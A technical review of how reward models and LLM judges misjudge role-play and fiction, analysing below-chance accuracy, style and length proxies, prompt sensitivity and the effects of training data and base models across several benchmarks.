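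Fein and colleagues treat these correlations as contamination of the scores, but some may reflect real quality. All five reward models favour replies that resemble Qwen2.5-7B's, perhaps because those replies are better. The Llama 2 results are harder to explain this way, because DeBERTa rewards resemblance to both Llama 2 models and the Skywork models penalize it. At least one of these preferences probably reflects something other than quality.

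The study provides little evidence on whether reward models prefer an assistant's voice to a character's. All ten language models are tuned to follow instructions, so the test compares one assistant's style with another's. The measure also subtracts whatever is unusual to all ten models, which would probably include a pirate's dialect. A preference for familiar styles might contribute to the leaning towards machine-written stories, but testing that would require human-written text.

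### Why style resists a simple correction

The method that nearly eliminated the hedging penalty deletes one direction from a reward model's internal vectors. Fein and colleagues argue that this can't work for style, because style is entangled with content and its effect on the score varies with the prompt. If replies in Qwen's style also tend to be clearer, deleting the style would remove some information about clarity.

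They also tested how much of each bias lies along a single direction. They trained a simple classifier to separate two groups of replies using the reward model's vectors, deleted the direction the classifier relied on, and trained a second classifier. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For hedging, the first classifier scored between 0.81 and 1.00 across the five reward models and the second between 0.52 and 0.56, so one direction had held nearly all the usable information.

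The first classifier scored only 0.66 to 0.85 on style, which fits the argument that no single direction captures style well. The second scored 0.53 to 0.62, close to guessing, so there is little sign that other directions hold the rest of the style information. That information may take a more complex form, or the two groups of replies may just be harder to tell apart.

In role-play, the right style and the right amount of hedging both depend on the character, so no fixed correction for either can suit every persona prompt.

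### The test that would settle it

A proper test would vary only whether the reply breaks character. Each scene would have a persona prompt, a short conversation and several versions of the next reply. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of how well language models keep to an assigned role, has written criteria that could define a break. Clear breaches of its rule for staying in character include mentioning safety rules or prompts and acknowledging that the scene is a game or fiction. For an antagonist, they also include showing genuine sympathy or turning into an adviser.

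In the smuggling scene, every version could begin with "Grain. You've seen grain before." and add exactly 11 words:

| Version | Added words |
|---|---|
| In character | Stamp the papers, officer. My crew wants its supper before dark. |
| AI disclaimer | I should mention that I'm an AI and this is fiction. |
| AI disclaimer in the captain's voice | Truth is, I'm only a machine spinning you a yarn, officer. |
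| Moral caveat | Smuggling is a serious crime, and nobody should ever copy this. |
| Softened character | Forgive my tone, officer. I truly admire the work you do. |

The third version separates the effect of the break from that of the assistant's phrasing. If a reward model gives a high score to the plain disclaimer but not to the one in the captain's voice, it is rewarding the assistant's style more than the admission itself. Similar pairs could test refusals. For a question about bombs, the test could compare the scores for "Bombs aren't my trade, officer. Ask me about grain." and "I can't help with that. Ask me something else." Both replies are nine words long, and neither contains any information about bombs.

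Human raters should check that the added lines are equally fluent. An assistant model's probabilities would be an unfair measure of fluency, because the model would probably assign especially high probabilities to an assistant's stock phrases. Raters who don't know the purpose of the test should also choose the best reply in each scene. This matters most for the softened version, since a captain who lies about her cargo might well flatter an official.

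The reward model would then score every version twice, once with the persona prompt $p$ and once with only the conversation, $0$. For each break, the lead of the in-character reply is

$$G_p = r(p,\text{in}) - r(p,\text{out}), \qquad G_0 = r(0,\text{in}) - r(0,\text{out}).$$

$G_0$ and $G_p$ can be compared because each is a difference within one prompt. A negative $G_0$ is not an error, because a disclaimer is reasonable when nobody has asked for a character. The error in question is a negative $G_p$ in a scene where people chose the in-character reply. If $G_p$ is also about equal to $G_0$, the persona prompt has little or no effect on the reward model's preference. If $G_p$ is negative but clearly higher than $G_0$, the prompt has an effect, but not enough to make $G_p$ positive.

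Some test scenes should require the assistant to break character, such as when a user sincerely asks whether a real person is replying or describes an emergency that is plainly not part of the story. Without such scenes, a reward model that always favoured staying in character would get a perfect score.

With 400 scenes, the sampling error on the share of pairs a reward model gets right would be at most about 5 percentage points either way. Using several alternative lines per scene would keep the result from depending on a single alternative. The test would need little computing. Zheng and colleagues estimate that repeating their reward-model experiments, with 485 requests under three conditions, would take fewer than 50 hours on a graphics processor. Most of the work would be writing the lines and collecting the human choices.

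## What does accuracy below chance show?

A reward model that guessed would pick the reply people preferred in about 50% of pairs. If its accuracy on a test is far below that, something about the replies must be steering it towards the ones people rejected. Accuracy alone doesn't show what that is, or whether the model would make the same errors on other pairs. Many of the lowest accuracy figures on the role-play and fiction benchmarks also come from so few pairs that bad luck could explain them.

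### The arithmetic

Suppose one reply in each pair has more of some feature, such as length. People chose that reply in a share $p$ of the pairs, and the reward model picks it with probability $q$. If the model's choices are otherwise unrelated to people's, its accuracy is

$$a = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

The two terms cover the pairs where people and the model both choose the longer reply and the pairs where both choose the shorter one. If the model chooses the longer reply in 80% of pairs ($q = 0.8$) and people choose it in 35% ($p = 0.35$), accuracy is 41%. If people had chosen the longer reply in 65% of pairs instead, the same model would have scored 59%.

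Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$a - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)(2q-1),$$

so accuracy falls below 50% only when $p$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of one half. It depends on the test pairs as much as on the model. Many combinations also give the same result. An accuracy of 41% could come from a strong preference ($q = 0.8$) on a mildly unfavourable test ($p = 0.35$), or from a weak preference ($q = 0.6$) on a test that consists almost entirely of counterexamples ($p = 0.05$). And the formula is the same for length, bullet points or politeness. If the long replies in a test are also the polite ones, nobody can tell from the accuracy which of the two the model rewards.

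RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy varies widely between tests. It gets 62.6% of the English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench right, where the chosen texts are longer on average. But it gets only 20.3% right on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu and colleagues built from Chatbot Arena votes as part of their work on BIASREDUCER. In every pair on that test, people preferred the less heavily styled reply, so $p = 0$ for style and accuracy is $1 - q$. The model therefore picks the more styled reply about 80% of the time. Because the test leaves out all the pairs where people preferred the more styled reply, this doesn't mean the model is wrong about 80% of ordinary chats.

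Most reward models also have some real skill, which can hide a model's reliance on a proxy such as length. Suppose people pick the longer reply in 35% of pairs ($p = 0.35$), and a model picks it in 95% of those pairs and 72% of the rest. The model picks the longer reply 80% of the time overall, but its accuracy is 51%. A score near chance therefore doesn't prove that a model is guessing.

Random mistakes in the labels pull a good model's accuracy towards the 50% expected by chance, and push it below that only if most of the labels are wrong. A systematic mistake, such as wrongly assuming that one type of reply is always better, can push it below 50% much more easily.

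### Which low scores are more than luck?

The accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/n}$ on $n$ pairs and $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75/n}$ on $n$ sets of four. It differs from chance by more than two standard errors about one time in 20, and by more than three about one time in 370.

The next table applies this to eight low scores. Its counts are inferred from the printed percentages, except for the totals of 1,133 and 600, which the papers state.

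| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Implied count | Chance (%) | Standard errors below chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM, StoryRMB | 14.9 | 169 of 1,133 | 25 | 7.9 |
| InternLM2-7B, StoryRMB | 18.7 | 212 of 1,133 | 25 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI o3, all Chinese writing | 42.0 | 252 of 600 | 50 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, English fiction | 40.8 | 131 of 321 | 50 | 3.3 |
| OffsetBias, role-play instructions | 32.0 | 16 of 50 | 50 | 2.5 |
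| AceMath-7B, Chinese poetry | 18.2 | 2 of 11 | 50 | 2.1 |
| OffsetBias, all of RoleRMBench | 47.2 | 204 of 431 | 50 | 1.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, English role-playing | 41.4 | 12 of 29 | 50 | 0.9 |

Ding and colleagues write that several reward models do no better than random choice on role-play, or do worse. The first part of that claim holds up, but the averages don't show that any model does worse than chance, because the two lowest are barely one standard error below 50%.

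OffsetBias's 32% on instruction following looks more serious. A guesser would do that badly on 50 pairs less than 1% of the time. But if the four weakest general models all guessed throughout, there would be about a one-in-five chance of at least one result this unusual among their 28 ability scores. The gap between OffsetBias's instruction-following score and its 41 out of 59 on safety is better evidence. It is 3.9 standard errors, too large to put down to luck even after allowing for all the comparisons one could have made. So OffsetBias probably isn't guessing. It tends to choose the right response on safety and the wrong one on instruction following, and the two nearly cancel in its average.

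In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying and colleagues call AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry a catastrophic failure and contrast it with its 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. These scores apparently represent 2 of 11 pairs and 8 of 13. The paper reports at least 20 pairs per category in each language, but every Chinese poetry score except one is a multiple of one eleventh. With 11 pairs, three more correct answers would have raised AceMath's poetry score to 45%.

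The English fiction scores come from more pairs, roughly 250 judging by the percentages. The 33.9% printed for both AceMath and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B would be about five standard errors below chance, but the probable copying error makes it unreliable. Two LLM judges, DeepSeek-R1 and ByteDance's Seed 1.6, provide clearer evidence. Both score more than three standard errors below 50% on English fiction, which suggests that some judges tend to prefer the stories annotators liked less.

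### Errors that many judges share

Thirteen of the 14 LLM judges score below 50% on English scripts, with an average of 32%. If the judges were independent, this would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. But they all scored the same scripts, and we can infer from the percentages that there were only about 23 pairs, so a few unusual pairs could mislead every judge at once. The judges probably share some preference that the annotators lacked, but it might not extend to other scripts. RM-Mistral-7B doesn't share it, since it gets 78% of these pairs right.

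A firmer case lies outside fiction, in Chinese promotional and communication writing, which includes advertisements, speeches and blog posts. All 14 judges score below 50% on this genre, averaging 37.5% on what appear to be 118 pairs. It also accounts for much of o3's low score in Chinese. The model gets only 33 of the promotional pairs right, but 87 of 172 fiction pairs, almost exactly half. So o3's 42.0% in Chinese, though clearly below chance, is not evidence against its judgement of Chinese stories in particular.

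The proxy in these cases might be the order of the texts rather than anything in them. The evaluation protocol in *Beyond Correctness* doesn't mention showing each pair in both orders. If the chosen text came second more often than first, a judge that favoured the first text would score below 50% even if it had no preference for worse writing.

### The firmest case

On StoryRMB, QRM picks the story labelled best 14.9% of the time. That is about eight standard errors below the 25% expected from guessing, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. QRM is below 25% on all five dimensions and lowest on characterization, where it gets about 20 of 215 items right. InternLM2-7B, at 18.7%, is also clearly below chance.

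InternLM2-20B is a doubtful example of accuracy below chance. Xia and colleagues print an overall score of 21.3% for it, but weighting the five scores beside it by number of items gives 23.0%, which is only 1.6 standard errors below chance. The same calculation reproduces the printed totals for QRM and InternLM2-7B, so the mistake seems limited to this row. A reader relying on the printed figure would conclude that the best general model on RoleRMBench is reliably wrong about stories, when it may only be guessing.

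Even QRM's result shows only that the model disagrees with StoryRMB's labels. It may not disagree with readers, because nearly half of those labels began as an assumption that the human-written story was the best.

### RM-Bench: style against correctness

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to produce this kind of failure and so expose one proxy. They collected about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, maths, code and safety, each with a good and a bad reply. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both. For the knowledge questions, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into a correct answer. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and used known solutions or automatic tests to identify the correct ones.

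Each reply then appears in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the good reply with every version of the bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups:

- **Easy:** the good reply has the richer style.
- **Normal:** both replies have the same style.
- **Hard:** the bad reply has the richer style.

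In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". The error barely lowered the score, and a few extra words outweighed it, raising the wrong version to 4.66.

In the formula, $p = 1$ for style on the Easy pairs and $p = 0$ on the Hard ones. A model that relied only on style would score $q$ on Easy and $1-q$ on Hard, which sum to 100%. The first Skywork Llama model scored 89.0% and 46.6%, which sum to 135.6%, and it got 74.7% of the Normal pairs right. Its judgments therefore depend partly on correctness, but when the two conflict, style outweighs correctness often enough to bring accuracy below chance, especially in maths (28.4%) and code (30.7%).

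Liu and colleagues present the 46.6% as the state of the art because the model that scored it had the best overall average. Other models in their results did better on the Hard pairs. SOLAR-10.7B got 69.4% of them right but only 57.5% of the Easy ones, so it apparently leans slightly towards plain replies.

Scores on the Hard pairs have since risen a long way:

| Reward model | Published in | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
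|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | *RM-Bench* (2024) | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | *RM-Bench* (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
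| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | *Patterning in Practice* (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | *Patterning in Practice* (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The best models in Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 series have nearly solved the benchmark, so scalar reward models can avoid being misled by style. But recently trained models can still be misled. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on the second version of the original Skywork dataset and got 42.4% on the Hard pairs. Accuracy varied by only about a percentage point across five training runs with different random seeds.

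Scores for the same model differ between papers, so comparisons across papers need some caution. RM-Mistral-7B gets 34.9% in the original paper and 44.6% in the BIASREDUCER paper, and InternLM2-20B gets 50.7% in the original and 62.8% in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper. The later papers may have used a revised version of the data or averaged the scores differently.

A reward model that isn't swayed by style can still judge role-play poorly. Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gets 86.5% of the Hard pairs right but only 64.2% of RoleRMBench. The Qwen3 version is 16 points worse on the Hard pairs but 6 points better on role-play. A preference for long, well-formatted text is probably not the main reason these models misjudge characters.

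### How to identify the proxy

To find out whether a reward model rewards a particular feature, researchers have to change or control that feature. Three kinds of test do this.

One way to test whether a feature such as length causes the errors is to match the pairs on it. If length is the cause, accuracy should recover on pairs of equal length, as it does on RM-Bench's Normal pairs compared with its Hard ones. If accuracy stays below chance, length can't be the whole explanation. But features are often correlated, and two stories of equal length can still differ in formatting, sentence rhythm and polish. Matching also leaves fewer pairs to test, which is a problem for a benchmark with only 11 poems.

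**Edit the feature alone.** Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 replies in Markdown and then remove only the markup, leaving the words as they were. They checked automatically that no formatting remained, and read through 50 of the pairs to make sure the content hadn't changed. For a prompt $x$, the effect of formatting on the score $r$ is then

$$\Delta(x) = r(x, \text{Markdown}) - r(x, \text{plain text}).$$

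A large $\Delta$ proves that formatting moves the score. Whether that is an error depends on what people want.

Researchers can also edit the reward model instead of the reply. Sun and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find the ten features that responded most consistently to Markdown. Switching these off raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, so formatting must have caused some of their errors. Most of the features that respond to Markdown are in the first few layers, where language models tend to process a text's surface form.

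Editing the last layer with the BIASREDUCER method also raised accuracy on the Arena pairs where people preferred the plainer reply. RM-Mistral-7B went from 20.3% to 56.1%, but GRM-Llama3.2-3B rose only from 36.2% to 43.6%, still below chance. Either the edits removed only part of that model's bias toward style, or something else also lowers its accuracy.

The proposed test for breaks in character scores every reply with and without the persona prompt. Researchers could also swap one persona for another. A curt answer suits a smuggler but not a hotel receptionist, so a model that ranks it above a polite one for both characters must be wrong about one of them. Removing the prompt is less informative for fiction, because a well-told story may well be better than a dull one whatever the prompt was. None of RoleRMBench, WritingPreferenceBench and StoryRMB includes a test without the prompt, although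 it would need no new labels.

The simplest explanation for why the model came to reward this feature is that it predicted people's choices in the training data. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people chose the longer reply in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models turned this mild tendency into a much stronger one. Favoring longer replies then lowers a model's accuracy on a test where people prefer shorter ones.

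The training method can also reverse a reward model's preferences. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) describes an experiment with simulated annotators, most of whom preferred GPT-4's replies to GPT-3.5's. A reward model that learned from choices between two replies reached about 70% accuracy. When the annotators picked the best of four replies instead, accuracy dropped below 50%, and the model tended to score GPT-3.5's replies higher than GPT-4's.

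An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of annotators like informative replies and 40% like concise ones, and each set contains three informative replies and one concise reply. The first group splits its votes evenly, so each informative reply wins 20% of the time and the concise one wins 40%. The standard model assumes that the odds between two replies don't depend on which other replies are in the set. This assumption is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (the "IIA" of the title). The model therefore predicts that the concise reply would beat an informative one two times out of three, but it would lose 60% of the time.

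### Why not just reverse the scores?

If a reward model is reliably wrong, one might think it would become useful as soon as someone put a minus sign in front of its scores. On pairs, this turns an accuracy of $a$ into $1 - a$. There is something right about the idea, because a model that is far below chance does carry information about people's choices, which a guesser does not. But the reversal only helps on pairs like the ones where the model failed:

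| Reward model | Test | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy after reversal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Arena-StyleConflict | 20.3 | 79.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | WritingPreferenceBench, English | 62.6 | 37.4 |
| OffsetBias | RoleRMBench, instructions | 32.0 | 68.0 |
| OffsetBias | RoleRMBench, safety | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | RM-Bench, Hard | 46.6 | 53.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | RM-Bench, Easy | 89.0 | 11.0 |

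A developer can't tell when to reverse the scores without already knowing whether people will prefer the reply with more of the feature, which is most of what the reward model was supposed to predict.

Reversal is even less useful with four candidates. A reversed QRM would pick the story it originally ranked last. QRM ranks the best story first only 14.9% of the time, but that doesn't mean it usually ranks the best story last. Excluding its top choice and guessing among the other three would be right 28.4% of the time, little better than the 25% from guessing among all four.

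Reducing the influence of the proxy works better than reversing it, but it also often lowers accuracy on other pairs. Wang and colleagues reweighted each training pair according to its effect on the model's losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, then retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on the Easy ones, leaving the overall score about the same. The model also became much worse at preferring a real answer to a refusal on harmless requests, which the researchers traced to a small group of training pairs. A version with finer targets gained 10.2 points on the Hard pairs and lost only 5.6 on the Easy ones. The older length corrections that Shinoda and colleagues tested have the same trade-off on RM-Bench.

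Reversed scores would do the most damage in use. The pairs in these benchmarks mostly contain fluent, sensible text, so accuracy on them doesn't show how a model will score other text. An ordinary reward model gives a low score to an empty reply, a reply in the wrong language or a string of random characters. If the sign were reversed, those replies would get the highest scores, and best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning would favor them.

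## Do the errors come from the data, the base model or the way the score is produced?

The training data are the best-supported cause. Changing the data can move a reward model's accuracy by more than 20 points, even when the loss and the base model (the language model it is built from) stay the same. The base model and the scoring method matter too, but neither explains the errors alone. Many reward models give the prompt too little weight, probably because of how developers trained them. Nobody has varied all these factors separately and tested the results on role-play or fiction, so their order of importance could change.

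### Do reward models take the prompt into account?

A reward model that ignored the persona prompt would score every character by the same standard. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that can detect this kind of error, although it uses writing styles instead of characters.

Language models first answered ordinary requests from public datasets, giving four replies to each request in different styles. The styles vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels of each, and any two styles in a set differ by at least eight levels in total across these qualities. A language model then read all four replies and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that reply would be the best of the four. In one set, about armed robbery, a terse definition suits a user drafting legal documents, and a long, chatty explanation suits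 a user preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so the 1,097 sets contain 13,164 prompts.

Each reply is right for its own prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model can't identify the right one from general quality alone. Ties aside, a model that ignored the prompt would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the right reply out of four exactly 25% of the time.

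The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of nine of the 24 evaluators. Qwen2.5-7B appears twice because Zhou and Li tested it with several scoring methods.

| Evaluator | How it scores | Pairs, all | Pairs, writing | Best of four, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 70.0 | 67.7 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four replies | 69.8 | 65.6 | 49.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 68.0 | 65.7 | 46.6 |
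| Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of answering "yes" | 66.8 | 62.4 | 43.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 64.7 | 63.5 | 42.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | Scalar | 62.7 | 62.4 | 39.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | Change in the reply's probability | 55.4 | 56.0 | 31.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 50.0 | 50.4 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grade from 1 to 10 | 43.8 | 33.0 | 20.0 |

The highest scores, 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on sets of four, come from different models. Both are far above what a model could score without using the prompt, so ignoring the prompt completely can't explain the errors of the better reward models. It might explain the errors of RM-Mistral-7B, which scores almost exactly what a model would if it ignored the prompt.

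Partial indifference is harder to rule out. Take any two replies in a set, together with the two prompts they suit. A good reward model should prefer one reply under the first prompt and the other under the second. Let $b$ be the share of cases where the model is right under both prompts and $n$ the share where it is wrong under both. In the remaining cases it prefers the same reply each time and is right once, so its accuracy is

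$$a = b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b - n) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(b - n).$$

An accuracy of 70% therefore means that the model correctly reverses its ranking in at least 40% of cases. In up to 60%, it may score the same reply higher whichever prompt it is given. Readers can't work out the actual share from the published averages, but Zhou and Li could calculate it from their existing scores.

They did measure whether each evaluator ranked the four replies in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt. An evaluator that ignored the prompt would always do so, but none of the 24 did in more than about 60% of cases. The evaluators evidently react to wording, even when the request stays the same. The measure is strict, though, because swapping two of the three unsuitable replies counts as a failure even though those replies have no correct order.

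RMGAP applies to role-play only by analogy, because Zhou and Li removed seed requests containing phrases such as "you are" or "imagine" so that an assigned role wouldn't interfere with the styles. It is also unclear how many of the remaining errors come from the reward models themselves. Language models wrote the prompts and replies and did most of the checking, while people inspected a fifth of the sets. The paper gives no accuracy for human raters.

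Still, the older Skywork Llama model gets 64.7% of these pairs right, only five points below the best model, but 53.5% on RoleRMBench. It can adjust to a request for a formal or a chatty answer, so its trouble with role-play is unlikely to come from ignoring the prompt.

### When the prompt conflicts with a model's habits

A persona prompt matters most when it asks for something a reward model would normally mark down, such as rudeness or a lie. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan et al., 2025) measured how well LLM judges handle this sort of conflict. Its benchmark has 3,725 pairs of outputs, each with a criterion that an annotator wrote, such as "provides a coherent chronological flow of events". Only 417 pairs are purely text, and the others involve images, video, audio or 3D models.

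The researchers first had each judge choose between two outputs without seeing the criterion. They then showed it the criterion and compared its accuracy on pairs where the criterion agreed with its first choice and pairs where the two conflicted. Accuracy was lower on the conflicting pairs, by 26.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

To interpret these gaps, suppose a judge applies the criterion with probability $k$, in which case it is right with probability $c$, and otherwise follows its own preference. Its accuracy is $kc + (1-k)$ when its preference agrees with the criterion and $kc$ when they conflict, so the gap is $1-k$. Under these assumptions, GPT-4o-mini followed its own preference about a quarter of the time and Claude a little under a fifth of the time. The true rates may be lower, because the conflicting pairs may also be harder to judge.

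Some evaluators barely respond even to an explicit instruction. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) took pairs in which one reply was clearly better and added a note that the user wanted bad examples and that poor replies should get higher ratings. An evaluator that followed the note would disagree with most of the original labels. On one dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with 86.5% of them, a scalar reward model built on Mistral 7B with 50.5%, and GPT-4 Turbo with 30.9%. These models are all old, and requests for bad writing are unusual, but a reward model may score a villain's lines as bad writing.

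Small judge models can even miss that a story doesn't match its prompt. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) gave seven 7-billion-parameter models pairs of very short stories, one written for the prompt shown and one for a different prompt. When asked which was better, the models chose the story written for the prompt shown only 50% to 70% of the time.

### Changing the data and nothing else

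The training loss may explain why ordinary preference data would produce this inattention to the prompt. Suppose a reward model gives reply A a lead of $d$ over reply B regardless of the prompt, and adds $m$ to the score of whichever reply suits the prompt. If the training data contain the pair once, with A chosen, the Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log \sigma(d+m)$. Training can reduce this loss by raising $d$ alone, for instance by scoring polite replies higher because they usually win, so the score need not depend on the prompt.

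Now suppose the same two replies appear under two prompts, with A chosen under one and B under the other. The total loss is

$$-\log \sigma(m+d) - \log \sigma(m-d).$$

For any value of $m$, the loss is smallest at $d = 0$, so a fixed preference only increases it. The only way to reduce the loss further is to increase $m$, which requires reading the prompt.

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset on this principle. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two completions and two contexts, with each context favouring a different completion. In one example, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A pupil in a nutrition class should get the essay about vitamins and history, and a pupil preparing for a business competition should get the one about sales. The researchers then continued training the Mistral reward model on about 34,000 samples that combined these pairs with ordinary preference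 data.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Context given as a one-sentence criterion | 86.7 | 98.5 |
| Context given as a description of the user's situation | 74.9 | 96.2 |
| Context given as a system prompt, from another dataset | 67.9 | 78.7 |
| Agreement with the original labels when the user wants bad examples | 50.5 | 29.3 |

In the last row, lower is better. The gains in the first two rows are on test pairs made the same way as the training data, so they partly reflect familiarity with the format. The 11-point gain in the third row is more informative, because those system prompts came from a different research group.

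In a cleaner comparison, Jin and colleagues trained two versions of a scalar reward model from MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small model that handles text, images and sound. One was trained on 248,000 ordinary preference pairs, and the other on the same pairs plus 69,000 with a stated criterion. Many of the added text pairs come from the Skywork preference data, with a criterion that GPT-4o wrote to favour one of the two replies. On the benchmark's text pairs, excluding ties, the model trained only on ordinary pairs got 62.3% right and the model trained with the added pairs got 85.8%.

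The base model and the loss were the same, so the 23.5-point gap comes from the data. The gap may overstate the benefit, since the second model was trained on more data, including examples in the benchmark's format. MiniCPM-o scored 74.0% when prompted as a judge, without any reward training. Training on ordinary preferences may therefore have made it worse at applying stated criteria, though the switch from judging to scalar scoring could also explain part of the drop.

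RoleRM is the nearest equivalent for role-play. It has the same Llama 3.1 base and type of loss as the first Skywork model but different training data, and it scores 88% on RoleRMBench, compared with 53.5% for the Skywork model. This is strong evidence that an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model with a scalar output can do the task. It is weaker evidence about why other reward models fail, because the role-play data could have taught RoleRM to attend to persona prompts, to recognize good dialogue, or just to handle the kind of pairs the benchmark uses.

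### How much does the base model matter?

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, enough to compare the effects of the base model and the data. The table shows average RewardBench 2 scores, in per cent, for different combinations of the two. The three Tulu models come from successive stages of the same assistant training.

| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
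| Llama 3.1 8B, before assistant training | – | – | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, preference tuning | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

On general tasks, the choice of base model changes the average score by up to 8.4 points with either dataset. With the base model fixed, the choice of dataset changes it by 3.4 to 9.6 points, so the two effects are about equally large. Each score is the best of several training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

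The effects on some skills are larger than the averages. For example, the Skywork data give a clear advantage in spotting off-topic answers. In mathematics the base model matters more, and the reward models built on Qwen do best. A reward model seems to get its knowledge from its base model, while the preference data determine which differences between replies it rewards. If that also holds for fiction, a base model that understands stories poorly would limit the reward model whatever the data. However, RewardBench 2 doesn't test fiction or role-play separately.

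The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models learned from the same collection of preference pairs but started from different base models, so comparing them gives a hint of how much the base model matters for role-play. The Qwen3 version scores six points higher on RoleRMBench than the Llama version. That gap is close to what chance could produce, and far smaller than the 35-point gap between RoleRM and the first Skywork model.

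### Does assistant training spoil a model's taste?

Another possible cause is the assistant training that most base models receive before they become reward models. This training makes a language model's own writing more predictable. If it also makes the model rate predictable writing more highly, it could help explain why some evaluators seem to undervalue human stories.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Every copy wrote 200 short stories, 20 for each of ten prompts, and judged 200 pairs written by the other family. They measured predictability by the average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gave the token. They then estimated how a judge's choice changed with the difference in predictability between the two stories,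 holding the difference in length fixed.

Training changed the models' writing a good deal but hardly changed their judgements. OLMo-2's later stories were 7% to 9% less surprising to a model from the other family, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten prompts, but the upper limit on the growth is about 2.7 points for an average pair and 5 for the pairs that differ most.

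OLMo-2 leaned slightly towards predictable stories before it had any assistant training, and later training stages added little. Some of this bias may therefore come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text in general. Zephyr had no such bias before assistant training.

Training did affect the judges in other ways. When asked which story was "more creative", both untrained models could distinguish a story from the same words in random order, but none of the five trained models could do so reliably. One Zephyr model picked the scrambled words 87% of the time. When asked which story was "better", all seven models passed the test. On that question, training strengthened Zephyr's preference for longer stories and OLMo-2's preference for shorter ones.

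These results weaken the idea that assistant training by itself makes models favour bland fiction. However, the study used prompted judges and did not test the effect of training a reward model on preference pairs, which could still create that preference. Every story also came from a 7-billion-parameter model, so the results don't directly show how such judges treat human fiction.

Reward models might also favour text from their own base model, but Fein and colleagues found no consistent pattern of this kind in their style test.

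### Does written reasoning help?

The results in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying et al.) cast doubt on the paper's claim that generative reward models succeed on creative writing because they write out their reasoning. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B gets 81.8% of the English pairs right and RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B gets 56.8%, although both belong to the same series, have the same size and write out an assessment before they choose. They start from different versions of Qwen, so the 25-point gap suggests an effect of the base model or of some interaction between it and the training.

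The stronger model also loses its lead on *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether evaluators pick the answer that suits a particular user. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B averages 67% across the three subject areas, behind the scalar InternLM2-7B at 71%. This suggests that written reasoning does not help with all subjective judgements.

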